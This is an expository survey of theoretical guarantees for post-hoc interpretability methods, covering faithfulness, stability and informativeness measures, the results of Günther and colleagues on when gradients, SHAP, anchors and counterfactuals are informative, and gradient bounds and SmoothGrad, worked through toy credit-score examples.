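# Theoretical guarantees for post-hoc interpretability methods

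## Post-hoc explanations and the questions put to them

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves and is produced without changing the model. A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network can run a second procedure on the network that gives each item on the application form a share of the score, or one that searches for the smallest change to the form that would turn a refusal into an approval. The alternative is to choose, before training, a kind of model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, calls this interpretability by design and warns that the boundary between the two approaches is blurry. For example, multiplying each coefficient in a linear regression by its feature's value and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, which most people would classify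 as a post-hoc method.

Most large neural networks have no known human-readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only way to explain them. These methods are easy to run, but it is much harder to say what conclusions their output supports.

Most of the theory treats the model only as a decision function, a map f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd), whose entries are called features, and returns an output f(x). A lender's model might take income, debts and years at the current address as features and return a score, which a cut-off turns into a decision. Two networks with different weights have the same decision function if they return the same output for every input, so an explanation that depends only on f is the same for both.

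An explanation can be global, about f as a whole, or local, about the output at one input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use the case of a network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method gives age one importance score for the entire model, while a local method gives it a separate score for every patient. Global accounts run into trouble when f is too complicated for any simple description to match. The usual argument for going local is that f may still be simple around one input. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, accept this argument but want to keep what a global account offers, a single picture that all the explanations fit. (Their method reads each local explanation off one huge decision tree, which it never has to write out in full.)

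### Families of methods and the access they need

| Family | What comes out | Access it usually needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attributions | A number for each feature, meant to express its part in one prediction | Queries, or gradients |
| Surrogates | A simple model fitted to imitate f, usually near one input | Queries |
| Rules and sufficient feature sets | Feature values that keep the decision in place whatever the other features are | Queries for an approximate answer, the model's structure for an exact one |
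| Counterfactuals | A nearby input that receives a different decision | Queries; gradients speed up the search |
| Training examples | The training cases that most affected a prediction | Training data, and usually weights and gradients |

The terms for access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and look at the outputs. Theorists call this query access. White-box access also includes the weights and the gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code and documentation, and a person can have all the weights without any of these.

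Some questions cannot be answered with some kinds of access. A bank could get exactly the same f from two different sets of past loans, so no number of queries to f will show which past loans led to a refusal. Casper and colleagues also argue more generally that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a person who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. Anything that person says about the untried inputs must rest on some assumption about f.

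### "Why was this loan refused?"

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, written amid a legal debate over whether people have a right to an explanation at all, give the example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000. The bank's explanation is that at £45,000, with everything else on the form unchanged, it would have offered the loan. This is a perfectly good answer to "why was this loan refused?". But the applicant may have wanted to know something else, and there are other exact questions that fit the same words:

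- *Would a slightly higher income raise the score?* The answer is yes or no. Anyone with query access can test it for a particular raise by adding £100 to the form and asking again.
- *Which features alone fix the decision?* A correct answer is a set of features such that everyone who matches the applicant on them gets the same decision, whatever else is on their form. A single matching applicant who gets the loan refutes it.
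- *Which training cases produced it?* Drop one past loan from the training data, train again with everything else the same, and compare the two scores. This is expensive, but it is a definite experiment with a definite result.

The answers can seem to conflict. Suppose the score is flat in income between £25,000 and £40,000 and then climbs steeply. A slightly higher income would not change the score of the applicant on £30,000, but an income of £45,000 would get them the loan. Both explanations are true, but someone who hears only the first may wrongly conclude that income is irrelevant, and someone who hears only the second may wrongly conclude that every extra pound helps.

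Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, find the same ambiguity in a thought experiment about a user, Alice, who asks, "Why is this email classified as spam?" She could be asking how engineers trained the spam filter, how its general rule for sorting mail applies to this message, or which words she would have to change to get the message through. They list seven questions Alice might reasonably ask and conclude that current algorithms address only one, which amounts to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people understand.

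That conclusion seems too narrow. A counterfactual explanation states a fact about one other input and does not represent the model as a simple function. Methods that trace a prediction back to training cases do use information about how the model came about. Still, the thought experiment shows well enough that the question itself is vague, and that no improvement to an algorithm will change that.

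The list of exact questions above omits "Which features were important?", although feature attributions are supposed to answer it. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) regard an explanation as a statistic of a function, which summarizes the function in a few numbers much as the mean summarizes a dataset. In their sense, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive idea and the relation between the two is clear. Their model of success is computability, because several different attempts to define it turned out to be equivalent. Different feature attribution methods, they point out, instead give very different numbers for the same prediction, so the methods cannot all be formalizing one idea of importance. Counterfactuals and rules do better by this standard, since it is clear which question each of them answers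 and which it leaves open.

Bordt and colleagues also discuss the main opposing view, that an algorithm's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own actions and so create trust or general understanding. They think the resemblance is superficial and that a single statistic is unlikely to capture anything as broad as trust.

An attribution can answer an exact question once someone specifies what "important" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask what the input is being compared to, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They hold that every attribution method assumes some answer to questions like these, whether or not its users know it. The comparison is with a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. The same loan applicant can get quite different attributions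 against an average borrower and against a blank form. Papers often leave such choices unstated. Haufe and colleagues complain that the paper that introduced LIME, a popular surrogate method, never defined which features would be the correct ones to highlight. Without that definition, importance is whatever the algorithm returns, so no result could count as a mistake.

For models with yes/no features and yes/no outputs, the question can be written as a logical formula. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a query language for this in *ExplAIner*. Its basic tests check whether every way of completing a partly filled-in form leads to approval, or whether every way leads to refusal. From these tests and a few comparisons between forms, a user can build the exact versions of many explanation questions, including the smallest set of features that fixes a decision. Arenas and colleagues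 prove that an earlier language, FOIL, cannot express that last question even for decision trees. They also show that if the basic tests run quickly for a class of models, a computer can check any fixed ExplAIner query on those models with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula.

### What a guarantee has to contain

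A guarantee starts with a question whose answer can, in principle, be checked. It also needs a model class, the set of functions that f is known to belong to before any explanation is seen, such as all decision trees of depth five or all functions whose slope stays below some bound. It must specify the kind of access to f and, because most procedures sample or approximate, how large the error may be or how often the procedure may fail.

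The main theorem of Blanc and colleagues has all of this, which makes it a useful specimen. Their model takes d yes/no features and returns yes or no. For an input x and a tolerance ε, they look for a small set C of features that nearly settles the decision:

Pr[ f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C ] ≤ ε,

where y is a random input. In words, among random inputs that match x on the chosen features, at most a share ε gets a different decision. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over a random x, their algorithm finds such a set using only queries. The size of the set is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the "average certificate complexity" of f, which is the size of the smallest set that fixes the decision outright, averaged over all inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the same quantities and d.

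Blanc and colleagues assume nothing about f, but the size of the set depends on how complex f is. If a model's decisions depend on nearly all of its features, the theorem allows a "small" set that contains every feature, which is worthless as an explanation. The theorem also assumes uniform random inputs, where each feature is an independent fair coin flip, and no real population of borrowers fits that assumption. Finally, the guarantee holds for most inputs, with probability 1 − δ, so it may not hold for a particular applicant. These limits are not defects in the theorem, but a lender who quoted it to a customer without mentioning them would be claiming something that nobody has proved.

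*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) borrows two terms from statistics. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. A proof that more samples bring the estimator closer to the estimand is a real guarantee, but it doesn't establish that the estimand is what the applicant wanted to know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also show, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, that unless the model class is restricted, even an exactly computed explanation may reveal nothing about the model's other predictions.

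### How often researchers state the question

Papers on explainability rarely define it formally, according to *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, mostly published in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% claimed to contain a formal definition of explainability or interpretability.

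The 11% figure calls for some caution. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Those 25 were spread over all the questions, so they show little about the model's accuracy on this one, and an error rate of three in 25 (12%) would be about as large as the figure itself. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, so the figure isn't specific to that field. But the share stayed between 7% and 16% at every conference in the main survey, and it was lower still in the papers they checked from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing one. The model would have to have misread many papers for most of them to define their goals.

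They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Eighteen had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore argue that research should put definitions and tests ahead of new methods, and they respond to several objections. One is that existing methods may be too broken to build theory on, so researchers should discard them and try others. They reply that foundations include goals and evaluations for future methods as well as theorems about current ones. Theorems about current methods are useful anyway, because many people rely on those methods. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods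 may help practitioners now, while theory takes years. Their reply is mostly a promise that foundations will help more in the long run, which a practitioner with a broken model could reasonably find unconvincing.

The comparison with deep learning is harder to dismiss. Working methods came first there too, and the theory still lags behind, so explainability could develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning's predictions got measurably better, which showed everyone which ideas worked, whereas explainability has no such signal. This seems right, and the 15 people who could not check their explanations are evidence for it. But 26 of the 34 also said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. That is a weak signal, because satisfied users are more likely to answer a survey, and earlier work found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations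 they had misunderstood.

### A toy credit score

A model with two features is enough to show that the trouble goes deeper than noisy estimates. Let

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2²

be a credit score, where x1 stands for income and x2 for repayment record, each on a scale on which 0 means none and 1 is the level of the applicant under discussion. The lender approves at a score of 0.5 or more. The applicant is at (1, 1), scores 1 and gets the loan. Someone with the same income and half the repayment record scores 0.25 and does not.

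Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and local surrogates can give different numbers for income and repayment record at (1, 1), each correct for a different question. The differences arise because the two features multiply. With either one at zero the score is zero, so the formula alone does not determine how to divide the applicant's score of 1 between them. Someone must first decide what to compare the applicant with, and how. Sampling error and lack of access to the model cannot explain the differences, because f is fully specified by a one-line formula.

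## What it means for an explanation to be true and informative

After a lender has chosen a method and what to compare the applicant with, someone still has to check that the explanation is true of f and that it adds information beyond the score the applicant has already seen. Researchers have many tests of whether an explanation is true but, as Günther and colleagues point out, they rarely discuss openly whether it is informative.

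### Faithfulness

The truth of an explanation is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might rely on a convincing but wrong account of how a model reached its prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't help identify these cases, since anyone who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation.

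Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so researchers test for it indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests:

- *Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.* A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- *A model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs.* A method that explains such inputs very differently is unfaithful.
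- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.* Researchers can then delete the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that these assumptions hold. The credit score x1·x2² violates the assumption of independent contributions, because income's effect on the score depends on the repayment record. They also expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. So they ask for graded measures of a method's faithfulness for particular models and inputs.

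Tests that delete features can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take three common measures and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the score on deleting that set, so a large drop counts as faithful. *Sufficiency* is the drop on deleting everything else, so a small drop counts as faithful. (The remaining measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the score changes that an attribution predicts and the changes that occur.)

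Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently even when a score has only three features. Suppose the score is 0.6·max(income, savings) + 0.4·(repayment record), an applicant has a value of 1 for every feature, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. One explanation consists of income and another consists of the repayment record. Keeping only income lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, while keeping only the repayment record lowers it to 0.4, so income does better on sufficiency. But deleting income changes nothing, because savings make up for it, while deleting the repayment record lowers the score by 0.4. The repayment record therefore does better on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct.

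Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people can read a bare list of features as several different claims about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation must determine which one is meant. US law, for example, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but lenders don't have to use any particular method to choose the reasons.

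Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two graded measures that need no deletions. Let x′ be a random input from the population on which the lender uses the model. Then

consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) | x′ gets the same explanation as x ],

sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) | the explanation of x also applies to x′ ].

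Suppose the lender explains an approval with "no debts". Consistency is 1 if everyone who gets that explanation also gets the loan. Sufficiency also counts people who have no debts but were refused with a different explanation, such as "no income", and each of them lowers it. This sufficiency is different from the deletion measure of the same name.

Dasgupta and colleagues work out these measures for several methods. SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, has perfect consistency. Its attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction, which is the same for every input, so two inputs with identical attributions must have identical predictions. Gradients alone don't have this property, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere even though its predictions differ. It is unclear what sufficiency would mean for SHAP and gradients, because a list of numbers comes with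 no rule about which other inputs it applies to.

Estimating the measures from data can be hard or impossible. The estimator compares inputs that share an explanation, so it needs explanations that recur. In an experiment on movie reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues tested a method called All Words, which highlights the whole review. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1 by definition, but the estimates were 0 because every review had a different explanation. They also prove that two methods can give the same explanations on every finite sample (with probability 1) even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5, so more sampling would not distinguish them.

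### Stability

The assumption about similar inputs leads to a second property that researchers often ask for. Günther and colleagues write E(f, x) for the explanation of f at x, and call it locally stable around x0, with radius r and rate δ, if

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ·‖x − y‖ for all x and y within distance r of x0.

Stability means that a small change in the input changes the explanation by at most a proportional amount. The model, the data and the method's settings stay fixed, so stability differs from robustness to changes in any of those.

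Stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is true. A lender who tells every applicant "income mattered most" gives a stable explanation that ignores the model. True explanations can also be unstable. Two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a split in a decision tree, go through different tests after it, and receive the same decision. Accurate explanations of their paths would then look quite different.

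### Explanations that add nothing

Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that repeats f(x): the model refused the loan because its output was a refusal. This explanation is useless, even though it depends on f, is specific to the applicant, and is not made up. It is also perfectly consistent, and it is stable in the sense that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, because similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations.

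All Words has perfect consistency and perfect sufficiency, but it would produce the same explanations for any model. Dasgupta and colleagues require a property that anyone can check without knowing the prediction. All Words meets that requirement, so they could not object on that basis that sufficiency doesn't apply here.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of a procedure that guesses the prediction from the explanation alone. The applicant already has the prediction, so they may learn nothing from the explanation even if the consistency score is perfect.

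To capture what the applicant learns, Günther and colleagues start from the model class, F. The prediction at x0 narrows it to

F_predict = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) },

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x0) = E(f, x0) }.

When several explanations would be correct, as with counterfactuals, F_explain contains the functions for which the given explanation is correct. The explanation is trivial if it rules out no functions, so that the two sets are equal, as they are for f(x) and for All Words.

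Ruling out one function is a very low bar. Take the gradient of a decision tree of depth three. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps at a split, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning this rules out only trees with a split exactly at x0, and moving such a split by a hair gives a tree that makes practically the same predictions. Günther and colleagues therefore look at predictions instead of functions. Draw a sample S of n random inputs, and let F|S be the set of all lists of predictions that functions in F can make on it. An explanation is informative for n if

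Pr[ F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S ] > 0.

For an explanation to be informative, there must be some chance of drawing inputs on which it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before. A method is informative on a class if this condition holds for every f in the class and almost every x0 once n is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if this condition fails for every f, almost every x0 and every n.

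This definition dates from the version of 30 November 2026. An earlier version compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each sampled input xi to get a label σi of +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels, and average over many samples and tosses:

R_n(F) = E_S E_σ [ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ σi·g(xi) ].

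A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its outputs agree with the coins as much as they disagree. A class that can produce any outputs between −1 and 1 has complexity 1. Under the earlier definition, an explanation was informative if R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

Günther and colleagues keep the older definition, based on a drop in complexity, as an alternative. A drop in complexity implies that an explanation is informative in the newer sense, but an explanation can be informative without one. For trees of limited depth whose outputs can be any number, complexity is infinite with or without the explanation, so it doesn't drop even when the explanation rules out some predictions. The newer definition makes their negative results stronger, because an uninformative explanation now excludes no pattern of predictions.

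### Straight lines and wiggly lines

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the recipient knows that f is a straight line, f(x) = wx + b, with w and b between −1 and 1. The prediction at x0 = 0 is 0, so b = 0, but w could still be anything between −1 and 1. F_predict is the set of these remaining lines. For a sample of one input x, the largest product of a line's output and a random sign (+1 or −1) is |x|. The average of |x| is 1/2, so F_predict has Rademacher complexity 1/2 for n = 1. The gradient at 0 is w, so once the recipient learns it, only one line remains and the complexity falls to 0.

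Now suppose the recipient knows only that f is differentiable and stays within some small distance ε of a straight line. One such function is

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.001·sin(1,000,000x).

It never strays more than 0.001 from the line 0.5x, but its slope at 0 is 1000.5, and a tiny step away the slope is about −999.5. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative on this class. The argument has four steps:

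1. Draw n random inputs. With probability 1 none of them is exactly x0, so a small enough ball around x0 contains none of them.
2. Take any function g in F_predict, whatever its gradient at x0.
3. Replace g by f near the centre of the ball, leave g alone outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between.
4. The new function has the same gradient as f at x0 and the same predictions as g on the whole sample. Since f and g agree at x0 and are continuous, a small enough ball also keeps it within ε of g's straight line.

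So every list of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. The gradient is correct, but it doesn't help with any other prediction. One more query, at x = 1, would be far more informative, because that prediction and the one at 0 together fix the underlying line to within a few thousandths.

### Results for the common methods

The same approach works for several methods. SHAP here means the usual "interventional" version, which fills in missing features with values from the data, ignoring how they relate to the features it keeps. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and debts below £5,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x0. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision from x0, and a strong counterfactual is the nearest such input to x0.

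| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if f is known to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with bounded gradients; any polynomial | A function with bounded gradient and curvature; a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision strictly between 0 and 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
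| Anchor with precision 1 | | A tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth; a function with a known Lipschitz bound, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The row for gradients is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose a score depends on one feature, is 0.4 at x0, has a slope of 0.5 there and never has a slope steeper than 1 in either direction. Before seeing the slope at x0, the recipient knows only that the score at x0 + 0.2 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Learning the slope doesn't narrow this range, because the function could bend immediately after x0. But if the recipient also knows that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the score must lie within (1/2)·0.2² = 0.02 of the straight-line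 forecast of 0.5, so the range shrinks to 0.48–0.52.

SHAP values at x0 depend on the average prediction and on the predictions at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. When features vary continuously, a random input has no chance of matching x0 exactly on any of them. A deep enough tree can therefore copy f on the inputs that share a value with x0, make any predictions on the sample, and use a spare leaf to make its average prediction match f's. A tree of limited depth may need all its leaves for the sample, leaving none to correct the average.

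Sums of one-feature functions are a surprising entry in the table, because people often regard such models as interpretable and SHAP works best on them. Each attribution equals the feature's function at x0 minus that function's average. However, if the one-feature functions can jump freely, their values at x0 give no information about their values anywhere else.

A simple function class isn't always enough either. Günther and colleagues consider functions of two features that are constant on each square of a grid. The recipient already knows that the average prediction is zero. All the data lie in the squares on the diagonal, as they would if an applicant's income band always matched their savings band. SHAP mixes one person's income with another's savings, which creates combinations that never occur. The attributions for a real applicant depend on predictions for these combinations, so they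 are uninformative about real applicants.

Strong counterfactuals avoid the negative results because, if an input is the nearest one with a different decision, every closer input keeps the original decision. Search procedures used in practice rarely guarantee that they find the nearest such input, so they return weak counterfactuals. Finding the smallest change to any single feature isn't enough, because it covers only inputs that differ from x0 in one feature, and random inputs almost never do. With a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steep f can be, a weak counterfactual also determines the decision for inputs near it. If the lender's cut-off is 0, the counterfactual scores 0.3 and f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then every input within 0.3 of the counterfactual gets the same decision as the counterfactual.

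Günther and colleagues prove that the methods in the middle column stay uninformative on those classes for any finite number of explained inputs, provided that the anchors don't overlap. Two overlapping anchors that each have exceptions can sometimes combine into one that has none. The result matters because people often average local explanations in the hope of understanding the whole model.

Instead of bounding the whole model, one can report a radius and rate for which each gradient is locally stable. This makes gradients informative on continuously differentiable functions with bounded gradients, where they are otherwise uninformative. Stability is very useful as an extra fact about f that someone has established and passed on, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers attach information of this kind.

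### Is the worst case fair to trained models?

The negative proofs rely on functions that training would hardly ever produce, such as one that bends sharply at exactly the applicant's position. These functions still belong in F because F stands for what the recipient knows, and most applicants know of no bound on how sharply their lender's model can bend. It is also unclear whether ordinary training supplies such a bound. Günther and colleagues point to work on image recognition, where the gradients of ordinary networks are often too noisy to interpret, while those of networks trained to withstand small input changes often make visual sense. That fits their theorem, although a gradient that makes visual sense is not necessarily informative.

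The demand for certainty is harder to defend. A function counts as excluded only if it is incompatible with the explanation. But someone who thinks smooth models are much more common than jagged ones would learn a lot from a gradient, even without ruling anything out. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work. It would still need an assumption about which models are likely, which cannot come from the explanation.

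The theorems also rely on continuous features. If a form has only yes/no questions and every combination of answers can occur, a large enough sample may contain all of them, and then any non-trivial explanation is informative. For a feature like income in pounds, which has many thousands of values, treating the feature as continuous is a reasonable approximation.

Every decision tree has finite depth, and a network built from smooth functions has bounded curvature on any bounded set of inputs. So most real models belong to some class on which explanations are informative, as long as somebody works out the bound and passes it on. But the bound can be enormous. In the example above, suppose the slope can change by a million per unit of distance instead of 1. Learning the slope at x0 then shrinks the range of possible scores from 0.2–0.6 by little more than a millionth. Under the definition,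 this is informative, just as the drop to 0.48–0.52 is. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they establish whether an explanation carries information but not how much. Practitioners need to know the amount, so a positive result without numbers should not reassure them.

### Informative explanations and useful ones

An explanation can also be informative about the wrong thing. The proof that SHAP is informative on trees of limited depth uses only the average prediction, which anyone can compute from the attributions and f(x0). A lender could therefore meet the same standard by publishing only that average. The average narrows down the model's behaviour, but it does little to help an applicant work out whether a higher income would change the decision. A more demanding test is whether the applicant can use the explanation to settle a specific hypothesis like this one.

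Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation. It is necessary when people want to draw reliable conclusions about the model's other predictions, but they sometimes want an explanation for something else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, since they would trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, but they would learn nothing about how the model treats other inputs.

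*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures usefulness for a fixed decision, such as whether to order a biopsy, with a payoff for each outcome. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of it. The paper proves that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both.

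This differs from the positive results of Günther and colleagues because the two groups assume different recipients of the explanation. The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how the features and the prediction relate to the disease, so no summary of them can add anything. Günther and colleagues' recipient doesn't know f and is trying to learn about it. A real doctor is somewhere in between, and may benefit from an explanation because it draws attention to something in the X-ray that they would have missed.

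How much explanations help real people is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. For a chest X-ray task, Guo and colleagues also estimated how much an explanation alone, without the X-ray, could help an ideal decision-maker. A similar case, with either the same prediction or a different one, would help more than SHAP or LIME attributions, but all of them would help far less than the patient's own data.

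## Gradients: the effect of a very small change

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, …, ∂f/∂xd).

For images, researchers usually display these slopes as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with the steepest slopes stand out. For the credit score f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², the derivatives are x2² and 2·x1·x2, so the gradient at the applicant's position (1, 1) is (1, 2). A very small fall in the repayment record lowers this applicant's score twice as much as an equally small fall in income.

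The gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes as the input starts to move away from x in any direction. If the features move together by h = (h1, …, hd), the output changes at the rate ∇f(x)·h, the sum of each slope times its feature's movement. But whether changes in two features are equally small depends on the units. If the lender recorded income on a scale where this applicant's level was 10 instead of 1, the slope for income would be 0.1, although every applicant would still get the same score.

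### From a slope to a finite change

Applicants care about changes of a definite size. To forecast one from the gradient, they need a limit on how quickly the gradient itself can change. Suppose it changes by at most β per unit of distance along the straight line from x to x + h, so that β bounds the curvature. Then:

1. The total change in the output adds up the rates along the line: f(x + h) − f(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + th)·h dt, with t running from 0 to 1.
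2. After a fraction t of the journey, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most βt‖h‖, so the rate differs from ∇f(x)·h by at most βt‖h‖².
3. The average of t between 0 and 1 is 1/2, which gives

| f(x + h) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·h | ≤ (β/2)·‖h‖².

This is the Taylor bound. Halving the change cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

Suppose the applicant's repayment record falls by 0.5. The gradient predicts that the score will fall by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, but it falls by only 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. Along this line the slope is 2·x2, which changes by 2 per unit, so β = 2 and the error is at most (2/2)·0.5² = 0.25, which equals the actual error here. Someone who knew only the original score, the gradient and β could calculate that the new score is between −0.25 and 0.25. The cut-off is 0.5, so they would know the applicant would be refused without querying the model again.

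A change in both features needs a larger β because the features multiply. For incomes and repayment records between 0 and 1, the curvature in any direction is at most 1 + √5, or about 3.24. If both features fall by 0.5, the forecast loss is 1.5 and the actual loss is 0.875. The error is 0.625, which is within the bound of 0.81.

The bound also defines "slightly" in the question "would a slightly higher income raise the score?" If a feature has a positive slope g, raising it by t adds at least gt − (β/2)t² to the score. This is positive for every t below 2g/β, so any increase smaller than that raises the score. For larger increases, the gradient and β alone don't guarantee a higher score.

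The curvature bound β must still be assumed or computed. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) assumes such a bound and uses it to limit how much the gradient can change within a given radius. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for computing curvature bounds for a network. Another option is to train the network to have low curvature, as in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022). Given such a bound, gradients are also informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues.

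Many networks have no finite β because they use the ReLU function, max(0, t), whose kink at zero makes the whole network piecewise linear. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) studies the regions in which such a network is a single linear function. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change that stays within one region. At the boundary, the slope can jump and the bound no longer applies. Measuring the curvature at sampled inputs would be misleading, because it is zero at almost all of them.

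### Flat regions, steps and wiggles

An applicant with full income and no repayment record is at (1, 0), where both derivatives are zero. Yet raising the repayment record to 0.8 would raise the score from 0 to 0.64 and get them the loan. The gradient is still correct, because the Taylor bound allows an error of up to 0.8² = 0.64 for a change of this size.

The lender's final decision jumps from refusal to approval at a score of 0.5 and is flat on either side, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, like a decision tree's. People therefore take gradients of scores instead of decisions. The score's gradient can show which way to move, but we need a bound like the one above to tell whether a given move crosses the cut-off.

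Wiggles cause the opposite problem. The function 0.5x + 0.001·sin(1,000,000x) from the previous section has a slope of 1000.5 at zero and a β of a billion. The bound guarantees that this slope correctly predicts whether the function rises or falls only when x changes by less than about two millionths.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that something similar happens in image classifiers. They moved from one photograph to another that looked identical to a person, and plotted the slopes for a single pixel along the way. The slopes fluctuated sharply, although the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradients:

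SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(x + zi), where each zi is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and preferred noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 samples. The averaged maps looked cleaner, but the researchers acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the original maps might be what the network relies on.

Let fσ(x), a blurred copy of the model, be the average of f(x + z) over the noise z. If f has no jumps, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad converges to ∇fσ(x) as the number of samples grows. For the credit score, fσ = x1·(x2² + σ²), whose gradient at (1, 1) is (1 + σ², 2). With σ = 0.5, the blurred score's slope for income is 1.25, while the real score's slope is 1.

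This argument holds for functions with kinks, but not for functions with jumps. For example, blurring a decision tree gives it slopes, but SmoothGrad on the original tree returns zero because the gradients it averages are all zero.

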